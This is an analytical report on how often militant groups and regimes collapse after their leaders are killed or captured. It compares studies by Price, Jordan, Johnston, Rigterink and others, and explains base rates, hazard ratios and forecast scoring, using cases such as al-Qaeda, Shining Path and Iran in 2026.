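# Forecasting collapse after leadership strikes on states and militant groups

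## What is a leadership strike, and what counts as collapse?

On 28 February 2026, an Israeli strike that relied on US intelligence killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader (Al-Monitor, *'Thought they'd never be caught'*, 2026). Forecasters that day had to judge whether the Islamic Republic would fall, weaken or carry on under another leader.

A leadership strike is an operation to kill or capture the top leader or leaders of a state or armed group. Most of the research calls it decapitation. It has been a staple of counterterrorism since September 11, 2001, but scholars still disagree about whether it works, partly because they count different things. Jordan's *Leadership Decapitation* (2019) counts 1,276 instances against terrorist groups between 1970 and 2016, combining arrests with killings and leaving out failed attempts. Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) counts only a group's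 primary leader or co-leaders, and separates out 95 cases in which a leader resigned, made peace, died naturally or was expelled by the group. Patrick Johnston, a political scientist at RAND, included failed attempts. His study, summarised in the Belfer Center's *The Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Combating Insurgencies* (2012), covers 118 attempts on insurgent leaders, of which 46 removed the target. He used the other 72 to estimate how insurgencies fare when the leader stays in place.

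### Five things that can follow

The most common outcome of a leadership strike is that a new leader takes over. Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, hoping to end his regime, but Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, replaced him. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) opens with this case because it shows the difference between a ruler and a regime. The paper defines a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences policy. In Iran, for example, it counts one regime from 1925 to 1979, under two shahs, and another since 1979, under Ruhollah Khomeini and then Khamenei.

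A leadership strike can change how an organisation behaves without causing it to collapse. In *Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime* (2026), Majid Yeganeh gives the example of Venezuela, where, after Nicolás Maduro was removed, his successor, Delcy Rodríguez, put up only token resistance to the Trump administration's demands. The attacker got much of the compliance it wanted while the regime survived. A successor can also take a harder line, because a foreign attack makes compromise politically riskier at home.

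A leadership strike may degrade an organisation, which here means that the organisation still exists but has lasting losses in capacity, such as carrying out fewer or less lethal attacks or being unable to hold territory. A strike can also lead a group to attack more. In an earlier study, from 2009, Jordan looked at three groups in detail, and the University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads* summarises her findings. Losing leaders made little difference to the damage that the Colombian guerrillas of FARC could inflict. Hamas and the Basque separatists of ETA responded with more or deadlier attacks.

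An organisation may also split into factions or cells that no longer answer to a single leadership. Splits are hard to score because the parent may disappear while its members go on fighting under other names. Mergers raise the same problem in reverse, and researchers settle it by rule. For example, one Salvadoran group joined the FMLN, an umbrella organisation, in 1980, and Price gave it the same end date as the FMLN, 1991.

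Finally, the organisation or regime may end, which is the only outcome that counts as collapse. Price considers a militant group to have ended once it has gone two years without a violent attack, and dates its end to the year of its last attack. Geddes and colleagues consider a regime to have ended when the basic rules about who belongs to the leadership group change, as they did in Iran in 1979. Neither definition requires that whoever carried out the strike got the result they wanted. The FMLN's end date is the year it signed a peace agreement with the government, and more than half of the regime breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues recorded led to another autocracy.

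These outcomes overlap. A group can acquire a new leader, lose capacity and split, all within a year, and still not have collapsed.

### One strike, several verdicts

After Osama bin Laden was killed in May 2011, a forecast that al-Qaeda would be degraded would have had some support, but a forecast that it would collapse would have been wrong. The US State Department wrote that the loss of bin Laden and other operatives put the network "on a path of decline that will be difficult to reverse." Ayman al-Zawahiri took over that June. By Jordan's account, al-Qaeda and its affiliates went through periods of decline, but bin Laden's death was not fatal to the organisation and new affiliates kept appearing.

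The same ambiguity appeared in Iran within weeks. President Trump declared in March that the campaign had achieved "regime change", according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026), while Iran was replacing its dead leaders and fighting on. His claim was defensible if the phrase means different people at the top, but not under Geddes and colleagues' definition, because Khamenei's son Mojtaba had succeeded to the same office in the same system.

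The time horizon matters as much as the outcome. Jordan's 2009 study counted a strike as a success only if the group was then inactive for two years, and 17% of 298 cases met this standard. Price objected that two years is an arbitrary cut-off, and compared using it to judging chemotherapy by its short-term effects alone. In his data, about 70% of the groups that lost a leader had ceased to exist by 2008. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, answered that only 30% of them had ended within two years of the loss, and that when a group fades ten years after a strike, something else may well have caused its end.

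Jordan's worry is fair, and Price's own table gives it some support: 44 of the 76 groups (58%) that never suffered such a strike had also ended by 2008, compared with 71% of the groups that did. Militant groups tend to end eventually, so almost any strike will count as a success if the horizon is long enough, but a short horizon will miss slow damage. A forecaster can't avoid this trade-off but can fix the outcome and the deadline before the result is known, and then stick to them.

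### Base rates and hazard rates

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. If 17 of 100 past strikes led to collapse within two years, the base rate is 17%, and a forecaster who knows nothing else about the next strike should start from that figure.

Choosing the reference class is harder than calculating the rate. Geddes and colleagues found that about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War led to regime change. That figure covers every kind of leadership change, and Jordan's 17% comes from militant groups, so neither was obviously the right rate for Iran on 28 February 2026. Using a narrower class can change the estimate again. The same three scholars argue in a later book chapter, *Why Dictatorships Fall* (2018), that the death of a dictator who has concentrated great power in his own hands is especially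 likely to cause a regime crisis.

A two-year base rate also doesn't show when the endings happen. The hazard rate is the chance that an organisation ends during a period if it has survived to the start of that period. If 10 of 100 organisations end in the first year and 9 in the second, the hazard rate is 10% in both years, because only 90 entered the second. The two-year base rate is 19%.

Some of the collapses that follow a strike would have happened anyway. Price estimated that the 207 groups in his data survived for 16.2 years on average. Under the crude assumption that the risk is constant over time, a group would have about a 6% chance of ending in any one year and roughly a 12% chance over any two years.

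Price's statistical model multiplies hazards. In symbols,

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β′x)

where h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at time t, x is a list of the group's features (whether it has lost its leader, whether it has allies, how rich its opponent is) and β holds the weight that the data give to each. The exponential of a single weight is a hazard ratio. In Price's own illustration, a ratio of 0.5 for having an ally means that allied groups face half the hazard of groups without allies.

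Readers easily mistake a hazard ratio for a forecast. If a strike multiplies a group's hazard by five, a 2% chance of ending this year becomes about 10%, and the group will probably still exist next year.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if, over many forecasts, events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of collapse in 50 separate cases is calibrated at 20% if 10 of the organisations collapse.

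Forecasters overpredict collapse when the average probability they give it is higher than the share of cases in which it occurs. For example, if ten forecasts average 35% and two of the ten cases end in collapse, the forecasters overpredicted by 15 percentage points.

Forecasts can be right on average but wrong for particular kinds of organisation, though. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of collapse to each of 20 organisations, half of them centralised and half decentralised (meaning that their parts can decide and act without orders from the top). If five of the centralised organisations and one of the decentralised ones collapse, the forecasts match the overall rate of 30%. But they are 20 percentage points too low for the centralised organisations, of which 50% collapsed, and 20 points too high for the decentralised ones, of which 10% did.

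The Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. In its now common form, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and more confident forecasts score better when right but worse when wrong. A 60% forecast of collapse scores 0.36 if the regime survives and 0.16 if it falls, while a 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the regime survives and 0.81 if it falls.

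Averaging the scores over many cases can be misleading when collapse is rare. Suppose one organisation in ten collapses. A forecaster who always gives a 40% chance of collapse averages 0.18, and one who always gives 10% averages 0.09. A forecaster who always gives 0% averages 0.10, which is nearly as good, despite never warning of a collapse.

### Who makes the forecasts

Five kinds of predictor come up in this literature, and they do not all produce something that anyone can score.

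Analysts reason from their knowledge of the case and usually express their judgements in words rather than numbers. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, called bin Laden's death "a very severe blow for al-Qaeda", a judgement without a specific outcome, deadline or probability.

Betting markets let traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens by a stated date. A contract that pays one dollar and trades at 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%, provided the contract's wording matches the outcome being forecast.

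Statistical models use past cases to estimate how features such as age, wealth or regime type correlate with collapse, and researchers then apply those estimates to new cases. Price's hazard model is one of these, although he built it more to explain the end of groups than to forecast it.

Network simulations represent an organisation as people and the links between them. The researcher deletes the leader and measures the disruption to the network. A forecaster must still convert that measurement into a chance of collapse.

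Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, take a description of the situation and reason towards an answer in text. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested several models on the first days of the Iran war. They asked 42 questions with checkable answers and gave the models only the news available at each of 11 moments. They caution that some events that have not happened in an unfinished war may still happen, which is another example of the horizon problem.

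### The claim under test

The common complaint that data-driven models overpredict the collapse of adaptive, decentralised adversaries is hard to refute as it stands. If an adversary is called "adaptive" because it survived, any prediction that it would collapse is wrong by definition.

A testable version of the claim is that, across a set of leadership strikes, the average forecast probability of collapse is higher than the share of cases in which collapse occurred, and that this excess is larger for decentralised adversaries than for centralised ones. Testing it requires fixing the definition of collapse and the deadline in advance.

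Suppose forecasts for centralised organisations average 40% and 20% of those organisations collapse, so the forecasts are 20 points too high. If forecasts for decentralised organisations average 30% and 5% collapse, those forecasts are 25 points too high and the claim holds. If 20% of the decentralised organisations collapse instead, the forecasts are only 10 points too high. Forecasters would still be overpredicting collapse, but decentralisation would not be the reason.

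The claim concerns the structure a group had on the day of the strike, so someone must also decide which adversaries were decentralised at that point, before the outcome is known. Price thought it was often impossible to verify how a clandestine group is organised, so he used whether it had one leader or several, a measure he admitted was weak. Johnston has argued that decentralisation can weaken an insurgency by making it harder for cells to communicate and move. Jordan replied in her review that this may be true of groups that scatter because of a strike, but that groups already decentralised when they lose a leader withstand the loss better.

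Jordan's review also makes an early, related claim that Price's theory would overpredict the success of decapitation, because it treats every terrorist group as held together by values that its leader has to articulate. This is a reasonable criticism of the theory's explanation, but it isn't evidence about calibration, since the theory assigns no probabilities to particular cases.

One surprising survival also cannot establish that a forecaster overpredicts collapse. Suppose a forecaster gave a regime a 40% chance of collapse and it survived. If the forecaster is well calibrated, survival had a 60% chance. If the forecaster overpredicts badly, so that only 20% of such cases end in collapse, survival had an 80% chance. Survival is therefore only a third more likely under overprediction, and an observer who began at even odds between the two should raise the probability of overprediction from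 50% to about 57%.

Even that is generous, because people pick out surprising cases after the fact, and the forecasts they forget are mostly the ones that came out as expected. Collecting more forecasts of the same event doesn't help much either. If a thousand people had each said on 28 February 2026 that the Islamic Republic had a 40% chance of falling, their forecasts would still count as a single case, because they all concerned the same outcome.

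## How often do militant groups collapse after losing a leader?

Most militant groups that lose a leader are still fighting two years later. In Price's data, 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader (about 30%) ended within two years, and Jordan's 2009 figure was 17%. Researchers argue less about these figures than about how many groups would have ended anyway and whether the survivors became more dangerous.

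The effect of losing a leader is hard to separate from the effects of everything else happening to a group under attack. One solution, the hit-or-miss design, compares attacks that killed or captured the leader with attacks that failed. Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* applies it to insurgencies around the world, and Rigterink's *The Wane of Command* (2020) applies it to American drone strikes in Pakistan.

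| Study | Cases | Outcome | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2009 | 298 strikes | Group inactive for two years | Groups that kept their leaders | 17% of strikes met the standard |
| Price | 207 groups, 204 losses of a top leader, 1970–2008 | Hazard of ending | Groups that had not lost a leader | Hazard 3.6 to 6.7 times as high |
| Johnston | 118 attempts in 90 insurgencies, 1975–2003 | Campaign ends, or government wins, that year | Failed attempts | Up 27 points (ends), up 32 points (wins) |
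| Jordan, 2019 | 1,276 arrests and killings, 1970–2016 | Group's activity and survival | Groups that lost no leader | No significant effect on survival |
| Rigterink | 45 drone strikes on leaders, 2004–2015 | Attacks per month | Strikes that missed | 48% to 70% more attacks in three of the next six months |

### Counting strikes and counting groups

Much of the gap between 17% and 30% may exist because Jordan counted strikes while Price counted groups, and a group can lose several leaders before it ends. Algeria's Armed Islamic Group (GIA) appears five times in Johnston's list of leaders removed between 1992 and 2002. If it had dissolved straight after the fifth loss, a researcher counting groups would have recorded one quick ending out of one, while a researcher counting strikes would have recorded one out of five.

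The 131 groups in Price's data lost leaders 204 times in total. Dividing his 40 quick endings by 204 gives about 20%, close to Jordan's 17%. The true rate per strike would be somewhat higher if some groups lost two leaders in their last two years. Jordan also included strikes on senior figures below the top, which should do less damage. Price and Jordan, who are usually presented as opponents, therefore roughly agree on how often a group ends soon after a strike. For a reader judging news of a single strike, the rate per strike is more useful than the rate per group.

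According to Price, Jordan's 2009 study concluded that losing a leader often prolonged the life of groups that would otherwise have dissolved. Price found that losing a leader made groups more likely to end. His model treats a group as intact until it loses its leader, and compares its risk of ending before and after the loss with that of other groups. The risk after a loss was 3.6 to 6.7 times as high, depending on whether he assumed the effect lasted one year, two years or indefinitely.

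### What a doubled hazard looks like

The multiplier shrinks as a group ages. Price estimates that a group of age t that loses its leader faces

exp(2.17 − 0.073t)

times the hazard of a similar group that has not. That works out at 8.8 for a brand-new group, 4.2 at ten years and 2.0 at twenty. He concludes that the effect may have disappeared by about twenty years, presumably because the estimate is by then too uncertain to distinguish from 1. The formula itself doesn't reach 1 until nearly thirty.

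Doubling is therefore a reasonable guess for an old group. Suppose such a group has a 5% chance of ending in any year while its leader is in place, and a strike raises this to 10%. The group still has a 90% chance of surviving the year. If the two hazards stay constant, the chances that it has ended by various deadlines are:

| Deadline | Leader in place | Leader removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 10% |
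| 2 years | 10% | 19% |
| 5 years | 23% | 41% |
| 10 years | 40% | 65% |

This strike fails four times out of five by Jordan's two-year standard, but it also doubles the group's risk of ending, which is the measure Price uses. Of every 100 groups that lose a leader, 19 end within two years, and about 10 of those, roughly half of the apparent successes, would have ended without the strike.

A difference in deadlines explains much of the disagreement between the 2009 and 2012 studies, but not the result in Jordan's 2019 book. In the book, she also compared how long groups survived, and found that groups that had lost leaders were no more likely to end than those that hadn't.

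The rank of the leaders targeted is one possible reason. Jordan's book covers the upper echelon as well as top leaders, unlike Price's data, and Jordan found that strikes on the top leader were more likely to end a group's activity. If losing a deputy has little effect, including deputies will lower the average effect. The mix of groups may matter too. In a set of reviews that Tankel introduces in *No Silver Bullets*, Megan Stewart, who studies rebel governance, argues that the groups Jordan finds resilient are better described as insurgent movements that use terrorism. Another reviewer, Craig Whiteside of the US Naval War College, objects that the book's attack counts for al-Qaeda in Iraq are far too low. This would affect Jordan's findings about activity more than those about survival.

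This doesn't show that the book is wrong. But "no statistically significant effect" means that the data are consistent with no effect, which is a weaker claim than that the effect is zero.

### Hits and misses

A government may catch a leader because the group is already failing, with informers coming forward and safe houses disappearing. Such a group would soon have collapsed even if no one had found its leader. In that case, losing a leader would correlate with collapse without causing it.

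Price tried to rule this out by looking at leaders who died of illness or in accidents, which don't depend on how well a government is doing. Groups that lost leaders this way were 2.5 times as likely to end as groups that didn't. He calls this impressive because a group whose leader is dying of cancer has time to prepare. The result is suggestive, but it is based on at most 16 such deaths and is significant only at the 10% level.

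Johnston compared insurgencies that lost a leader with insurgencies whose leader survived an attempt. Governments choose when to target a leader, but small accidents can decide whether a particular attempt succeeds. In one of his examples, Russian agents hid explosives in a car that was due to carry the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev in Moscow, but Dudayev's itinerary changed and he rode with a different driver. If chance decides which attempts succeed, the two sets of insurgencies should otherwise be alike, and any later difference between them is the effect of losing the leader.

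He estimates that difference with a regression on the years in which someone attempted to remove a leader:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × SUCCESS + βX + ε

Y is the outcome (for instance, 1 if the campaign ended that year and 0 if it didn't). SUCCESS is 1 if the attempt removed the leader and 0 if every attempt that year failed. X holds other features of the attempt, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The main coefficient, β₁, is the average difference in Y between successes and failures with the same X. Johnston checked whether successes and failures were similar beforehand in regime type, wealth, population, military personnel, terrain and distance from the capital. Only population came close to differing, with successes tending to occur in more populous countries.

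Removing the leader made the campaign 27 percentage points more likely to end that year and the government 32 points more likely to win. These estimates are based on only 103 campaign-years, so their margins are wide, at roughly 12 to 43 points for the first and 18 to 46 for the second.

Johnston also compared both with years in which nobody made an attempt, because the gap could have arisen if failures made campaigns less likely to end. In the simplest version of that comparison, campaigns ended in about 32% of the years with a successful removal, 3% of the years with only failed attempts and 4% of the years with no attempt. Failed attempts apparently changed little, while successful ones made a big difference, although about two-thirds of campaigns still continued past the end of the year. Johnston warns against treating removal as a "silver bullet".

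The outcome he measures also differs from collapse as defined here. A campaign ends in his data when violence drops below a minimal threshold, but an insurgent group can stop fighting or sign an agreement and still exist.

Jordan's 2012 review objected that Johnston included insurgencies whether or not they had attacked civilians, so his sample differs from the terrorist groups in most of this literature. His data stop at 2003, and she argues that many later strikes failed to destroy or even seriously weaken their targets. He also studied only top leaders, which may bias the results towards success. Her most basic objection is that the organisations in his comparison group, whose leaders survived one attempt, may well have lost a leader at some other time. She wants the comparison to use groups that never lost one.

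The objection about dates is a good reason not to apply the 27-point gap to a present-day jihadist group. The objection about controls seems weaker, because if earlier losses had damaged some of the comparison groups, that would make failed attempts look more like successful ones and shrink the gap rather than create it. The comparison with years without an attempt also partly provides what she asks for.

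The studies disagree about how a group's age affects its resilience and whether killing leaders has a different effect from capturing them. Price and Jordan both found that older groups withstand the loss of a leader better, whereas Johnston found a larger effect in campaigns more than ten years old (46 points) than in younger ones (28 points). Jordan replied that a ten-year cutoff is too early to detect a change that she and Price both found at about twenty years. Johnston also had only 27 observations of long campaigns. He found that killing leaders raised the chance of a campaign ending by 38 points, while capturing them made almost no difference. Price found no statistically significant difference between the effects of killing and capture.

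### Whether attacks rise or fall

A group that survives may attack less because it has lost skilled people. It may instead attack more because its members want revenge, want to prove they can still fight, or no longer have anyone restraining them. Jordan cites the assassination of Yahya Ayyash, Hamas's chief bomb-maker, which observers said led directly to four bus bombings that killed more than fifty people.

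Johnston found less violence on average after a leader was removed than after a failed attempt, but this result depends heavily on which controls he includes. When he controlled for the method of attack and the region, removing the leader was associated with about half as many insurgent attacks. Without those controls, he found no significant effect, and the estimated number of attacks was slightly higher after a removal. If chance decided which attempts succeeded, adding controls shouldn't change the estimates this much, so the violence results deserve less confidence than the results about campaigns ending.

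Rigterink got the opposite result with a more careful version of the same design. She coded 443 accounts of drone strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas, collected by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. These described 137 strikes on a named "leader". She suspected that officials and reporters overstate the rank of people killed in strikes, so she kept only the strikes on people whom a Stanford University project on militant groups independently listed as leaders. That left 45 strikes, of which 15 killed the target and 30 missed.

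She then compared the change in each group's attacks after a hit with the change after a miss, adjusting for differences between groups and for trends over time. The trends matter because drones became more accurate, so hits came later than misses on average (2012 versus 2010). She argues that earlier hit-or-miss studies lacked the data to adjust for both group differences and trends.

After strikes that missed their leader, groups averaged seven attacks a month. After strikes that killed the leader, they carried out 48% more attacks than after a miss in the second month, 70% more in the third and 53% more in the sixth. The other months showed no significant change, and there was no detectable effect after the seventh. Missed strikes had no detectable effect on the number of attacks.

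Rigterink argues that leaders restrain their followers. A leader with a long-term strategy may see that killing civilians costs the group support, while the men carrying out the attacks care less about that. A new leader has less authority and, after the strike on the previous leader, good reason to avoid using the phone, which makes followers harder to restrain. Consistent with this, Rigterink found that after a hit groups attacked more civilian and private targets, carried out more attacks that nobody claimed, and were more likely to splinter or fight among themselves. The rise was larger in groups that had depended more on central control.

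The finding is based on 45 strikes against only five organisations, and six of the 15 hits were on al-Qaeda. Rigterink counts attacks by al-Qaeda's branches as al-Qaeda's own. Al-Qaeda proper carried out 30 attacks in the period, while its branch in the Arabian Peninsula carried out 907 and its branch in Iraq 637. The effect disappears if most of the branches are left out. She argues that leaders in Pakistan did try to direct the branches, but concedes that a reader who disagrees may have to conclude that killing leaders has no effect on the number of attacks. The result is also weaker when all 137 strikes are used.

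Even taken at face value, the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Attacks can surge for a few months during a longer decline, and Johnston's yearly totals include the months before the attempt as well as those after it. Attacks can also become more frequent but less deadly. Johnston mentions the political scientist Daniel Byman's observation that Israel's killings of Hamas leaders had this effect, though Rigterink looked for a similar drop in victims per attack and did not find it. Where attacks are counted also matters. By Rigterink's account, earlier research generally found that drone strikes reduced violence inside the tribal areas, while she counted attacks anywhere in the world.

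### Two theories of survival

According to Price, killing a leader can destroy an organisation only if the leader matters and is hard to replace. He argues that terrorist groups meet both conditions because they are violent, clandestine and built on values.

People who face danger together form tight groups around a charismatic figure, and these groups cope badly with a change of leader. Leaders of secret organisations are reluctant to write down how the organisation works, because the police might find the notes, and to train a deputy, because they fear a coup. The Palestinian militant Abu Nidal, convinced that his followers were plotting against him, had 170 of them killed in a single night. Followers who joined for a cause also need someone to interpret it. After police in Japan arrested the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, a sect with an elaborate theology of its own, membership fell by more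 than 90% during the 1990s. Price's theory excludes drug cartels, because money reliably attracts successors.

In her 2019 book, Jordan names three things that protect a group from collapsing after it loses a leader. A bureaucracy, with divided responsibilities and settled rules, lets work continue and makes a successor easier to install. Popular support supplies recruits, money and legitimacy. An ideology that already belongs to a community, as religious and separatist ideologies often do, doesn't need a particular person to explain it.

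Jordan's earlier review disputes each step of Price's account. She notes that he never defines charisma, and that a founder's charisma can be turned into rules and offices that outlast the founder, as the sociologist Max Weber argued. Al-Qaeda in Iraq developed bureaucratic habits, including the use of documents, despite its secrecy. Terrorist groups can also pay their members, so organisations built on values are not clearly distinct from those built on profit. Price's three traits might explain why terrorist groups are more fragile than companies or cartels, but not why some terrorist groups survive a strike and others collapse. Price has maintained his argument, and Rigterink cites his 2019 book among the work concluding that killing leaders speeds up a group's decline.

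The theories clash most directly over religious groups. Jordan expects them to be resilient. Price found that they were almost five times as likely to end as nationalist groups after losing a leader. The counts in his table, before any statistical adjustment, suggest how both could be right:

| Type of group | Ended, among groups that lost a leader | Ended, among groups that did not |
|---|---|---|
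| Religious | 17 of 36 (47%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Nationalist | 23 of 36 (64%) | 23 of 38 (61%) |
| Left-wing | 49 of 55 (89%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |

Religious groups that had lost a leader were twice as likely to have ended as those that had not, while nationalist groups showed hardly any difference. But religious groups that had lost a leader were less likely to have ended than nationalist groups that had not. Losing a leader seems to raise religious groups' risk of ending more in relative terms, but from a much lower starting point. Price's text gives slightly lower counts for religious groups than his table does. A forecaster who learned only that religious groups are "easier to destroy" after a strike, as Price puts it, would probably overestimate the chance that the next one will collapse.

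Jordan has also made testable predictions. After bin Laden's death, she argued in *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* that the loss was unlikely to cause al-Qaeda significant decline. Price expected it to raise al-Qaeda's chances of ending, though by much less than it would have in the group's early years, and he pointed to signs of an unstable succession. In her book, Jordan wrote that if the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, were captured or killed, the group should choose a successor easily and recover quickly. Baghdadi died in a US raid in 2019. Whiteside, in the reviews that Tankel introduced, reports that the group installed a new caliph under an assumed name and that none of its outlying provinces renounced their allegiance. This supports Jordan's theory, although a forecaster who knew only that most groups survive would have made the same prediction.

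Neither theory is really about decentralisation, and these studies offer little direct evidence on whether decentralised groups survive strikes more often than centralised ones. Jordan thinks bureaucracy protects a group, but a bureaucracy has ranks and rules and can be quite centralised. Price used a rough measure of structure, whether a group had one leader or several, and found that it made no significant difference. Johnston speculates that removing leaders may work well against loosely organised Islamist insurgencies, but he had only ten removals of Islamist leaders to study, and the result was not significant.

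### Shining Path after Guzmán

Peru's Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency, looked like an ideal target under Price's theory. Its doctrine was founder Abimael Guzmán's personal reading of Marxism, and according to a passage Price quotes, Guzmán feared a coup so much that he "readied none to command in his absence." In 1992 the Peruvian authorities captured him and other leaders. Johnston writes that this "crippled the group's bid for power", and Price lists Shining Path among the groups whose collapse scholars have attributed to a leader's arrest.

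In Jordan's account, by contrast, Shining Path withstood Guzmán's capture in 1992. It had an organised hierarchy and a good deal of local support, and its members had absorbed his ideas so thoroughly that they no longer needed him to explain them. She dates the significant fall in the group's activity to 1999, when the authorities arrested a later leader, Óscar Ramírez Durand. By then it had lost many of its members and most of its organisational strength.

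The two accounts are compatible if they describe different things, since an insurgency can lose any realistic prospect of taking over the state and still kill people for years. In this report's terms, Guzmán's capture led to degradation, not collapse. Shining Path never came to rule Peru, but a 1992 forecast that it would be gone by 1994 would have been wrong.

The cause of the group's weakness by 1999 remains in dispute. Jordan attributes it to the loss of support and the decay of the bureaucracy, but both happened in the years after Guzmán's capture and may have partly resulted from it. If so, the 1992 arrest did much of the damage slowly, and a two-year test would miss it. If Peru's wider campaign against the group was responsible instead, the long-horizon view overstates the arrest's effect. One case can't settle this, because nobody can observe what would have happened to Shining Path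 if it had kept its leader. Johnston's method doesn't help either, since it measures effects only in the year of the removal.

### Where the evidence agrees

The studies support a collapse rate of about one in five per strike, or nearly one in three per group, within two years. They disagree on how many of those collapses the strikes caused. Price's 30% corresponds to a yearly hazard of about 17%. Dividing that by his multipliers of 3.6 and 6.7 implies that, very roughly, 5% to 9% of the groups would have ended within two years with their leaders in place, so the strikes caused most of the quick endings. Jordan's 2019 results give no reason to think the strikes caused any. Johnston's comparison is arguably the best at separating cause from coincidence, and its results support Price's view, but it covers insurgent campaigns before 2003 and measures an outcome broader than collapse. For young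 groups with weak organisations, losing a leader probably makes collapse much more likely but still leaves the chance low. The evidence for a large effect on old, popular and bureaucratic groups is weak.

The evidence on violence is weaker. Johnston's finding that violence falls depends on his choice of controls, and Rigterink's finding that it rises depends on how she treats al-Qaeda's branches. Neither finding justifies a confident forecast that violence will rise or fall over a year or more. Attacks could plausibly rise in the first six months, particularly if the dead leader had tightly controlled the group, but such a rise is little help in predicting whether the group will last.

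## How often do regimes fall when their leader is killed, captured or dies?

When a dictator dies of natural causes, the regime is usually still in power a year later. Researchers have counted those cases carefully, but they offer much less on the cases that matter more to military planners, in which an assassin kills the ruler, a foreign army invades and removes him, or a foreign power removes him without invading. Forecasters often apply the rate from one kind of case to another, which can change a forecast by 40 percentage points or more.

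### Natural death

In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012 (they summarised the results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*). The regime was intact the following year in 87% of cases and still in power after five years in 76%. About 10 of the 79 regimes had therefore fallen by the following year. With so few cases, the underlying rate of collapse could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 22%.

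Coups occurred in 6% of the years in which a dictator died, compared with 32% of the years in which an autocrat left power in another way. When a death brought down the regime, a new dictatorship followed 70% of the time.

Their explanation is that a ruler who dies in office leaves behind supporters with privileges that a fight over the succession would put at risk. Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, died in September 2016 without an agreed successor. Under the constitution, the chairman of the Senate should have taken over, but the elite chose the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, and the regime survived.

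About 5% of autocracies break down in an average year. The supplement to Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020), *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, records 300 regime breakdowns in 5,723 years of autocratic rule since 1900. At that rate, 24% of autocracies would end within any five-year period, the same share that ended within five years of a leader's natural death. But more than half of the endings after a death came by the following year, so a death does seem to raise the risk for a short time. It may also raise the risk more than this comparison suggests. Dictators who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways, so their regimes were probably safer than average to begin with.

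Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that after all other kinds of exit, only 43% of regimes were intact the following year and 32% after five years. The university's press release, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), lists coups, civil wars and foreign intervention among these exits. In many such cases the ruler left because the regime was already falling. A revolution that drives out a dictator, for example, ends his regime at the same time. Forecasters therefore can't read the 57% failure rate as the effect of losing a leader.

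A ruler killed by a foreign missile hadn't lost his supporters, unlike one overthrown by his own generals. In that respect, his death is more like one from a heart attack than like a coup. But illness usually gives the elite time to prepare, and a missile strike can kill other senior officials, such as the defence minister, at the same time.

Another article by the same researchers, which the Israeli site Madan republished, gives a survival rate of 92% rather than 87%, based on 79 deaths between 1946 and 2014. It doesn't specify how long the regime had to last after the death, so a shorter period may explain the higher figure. The difference between an 8% and a 13% collapse rate matters much less than whether the rate is drawn from natural deaths or coups.

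### Assassination

The best evidence on assassination comes from *Hit or Miss?*, a 2009 paper by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken. They collected data on 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. They analysed these with the hit-or-miss design that Johnston and Rigterink later applied to militant groups.

Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found that a transition to democracy was about 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt. Assassinations of democratic leaders had no comparable effect on institutions.

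This is the strongest evidence that a ruler's death can itself change a political system. It doesn't show how often regimes survive, though, and no study named here gives that rate for assassinations. Jones and Olken measured how democratic a country was, not whether the same group stayed in charge. If one military clique overthrows another by force, the regime has ended but the country is no more democratic.

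Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that when leaders left office other than by natural death, 46% of the regimes that fell gave way to democracy. If assassinations follow the same pattern, a 13-point increase in the chance of democratisation implies an increase of about 28 points in the chance of regime collapse. This rough estimate is fragile because it combines two datasets that define democracy differently, and the 13-point figure is based on a few dozen deaths. It does suggest that forecasters shouldn't treat a killing like a natural death.

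Few if any of these assassins belonged to a foreign air force at war with the country. Citizens may blame the regime's failings for a killing by a domestic gunman, but they are less likely to do so when the killer is a foreign state that is also bombing their cities.

### Removal by foreign forces

*Catastrophic Success* (Downes, 2023) is the largest study of leaders removed by foreigners. It covers about 120 forced removals between 1816 and 2011, nearly a third of them by the United States, according to Al Majalla's *American-led regime change is usually disastrous*.

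More than 40% of states where another state imposed regime change had a civil war within ten years, according to an extract from Downes's essay in Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*. Downes also finds that imposed regime change makes the violent removal of later leaders more likely and doesn't reduce conflict between the intervening state and its target.

The extract describes three ways that removing a regime can lead to civil war. The fighting that removes the old rulers may turn into a civil war. The losers may regroup and fight on, as the Khmer Rouge did from the jungle for a decade after Vietnam drove them from power in Cambodia. Or the new government may provoke a rebellion by reversing popular policies, as Guatemala's American-backed rulers did when they undid land reform.

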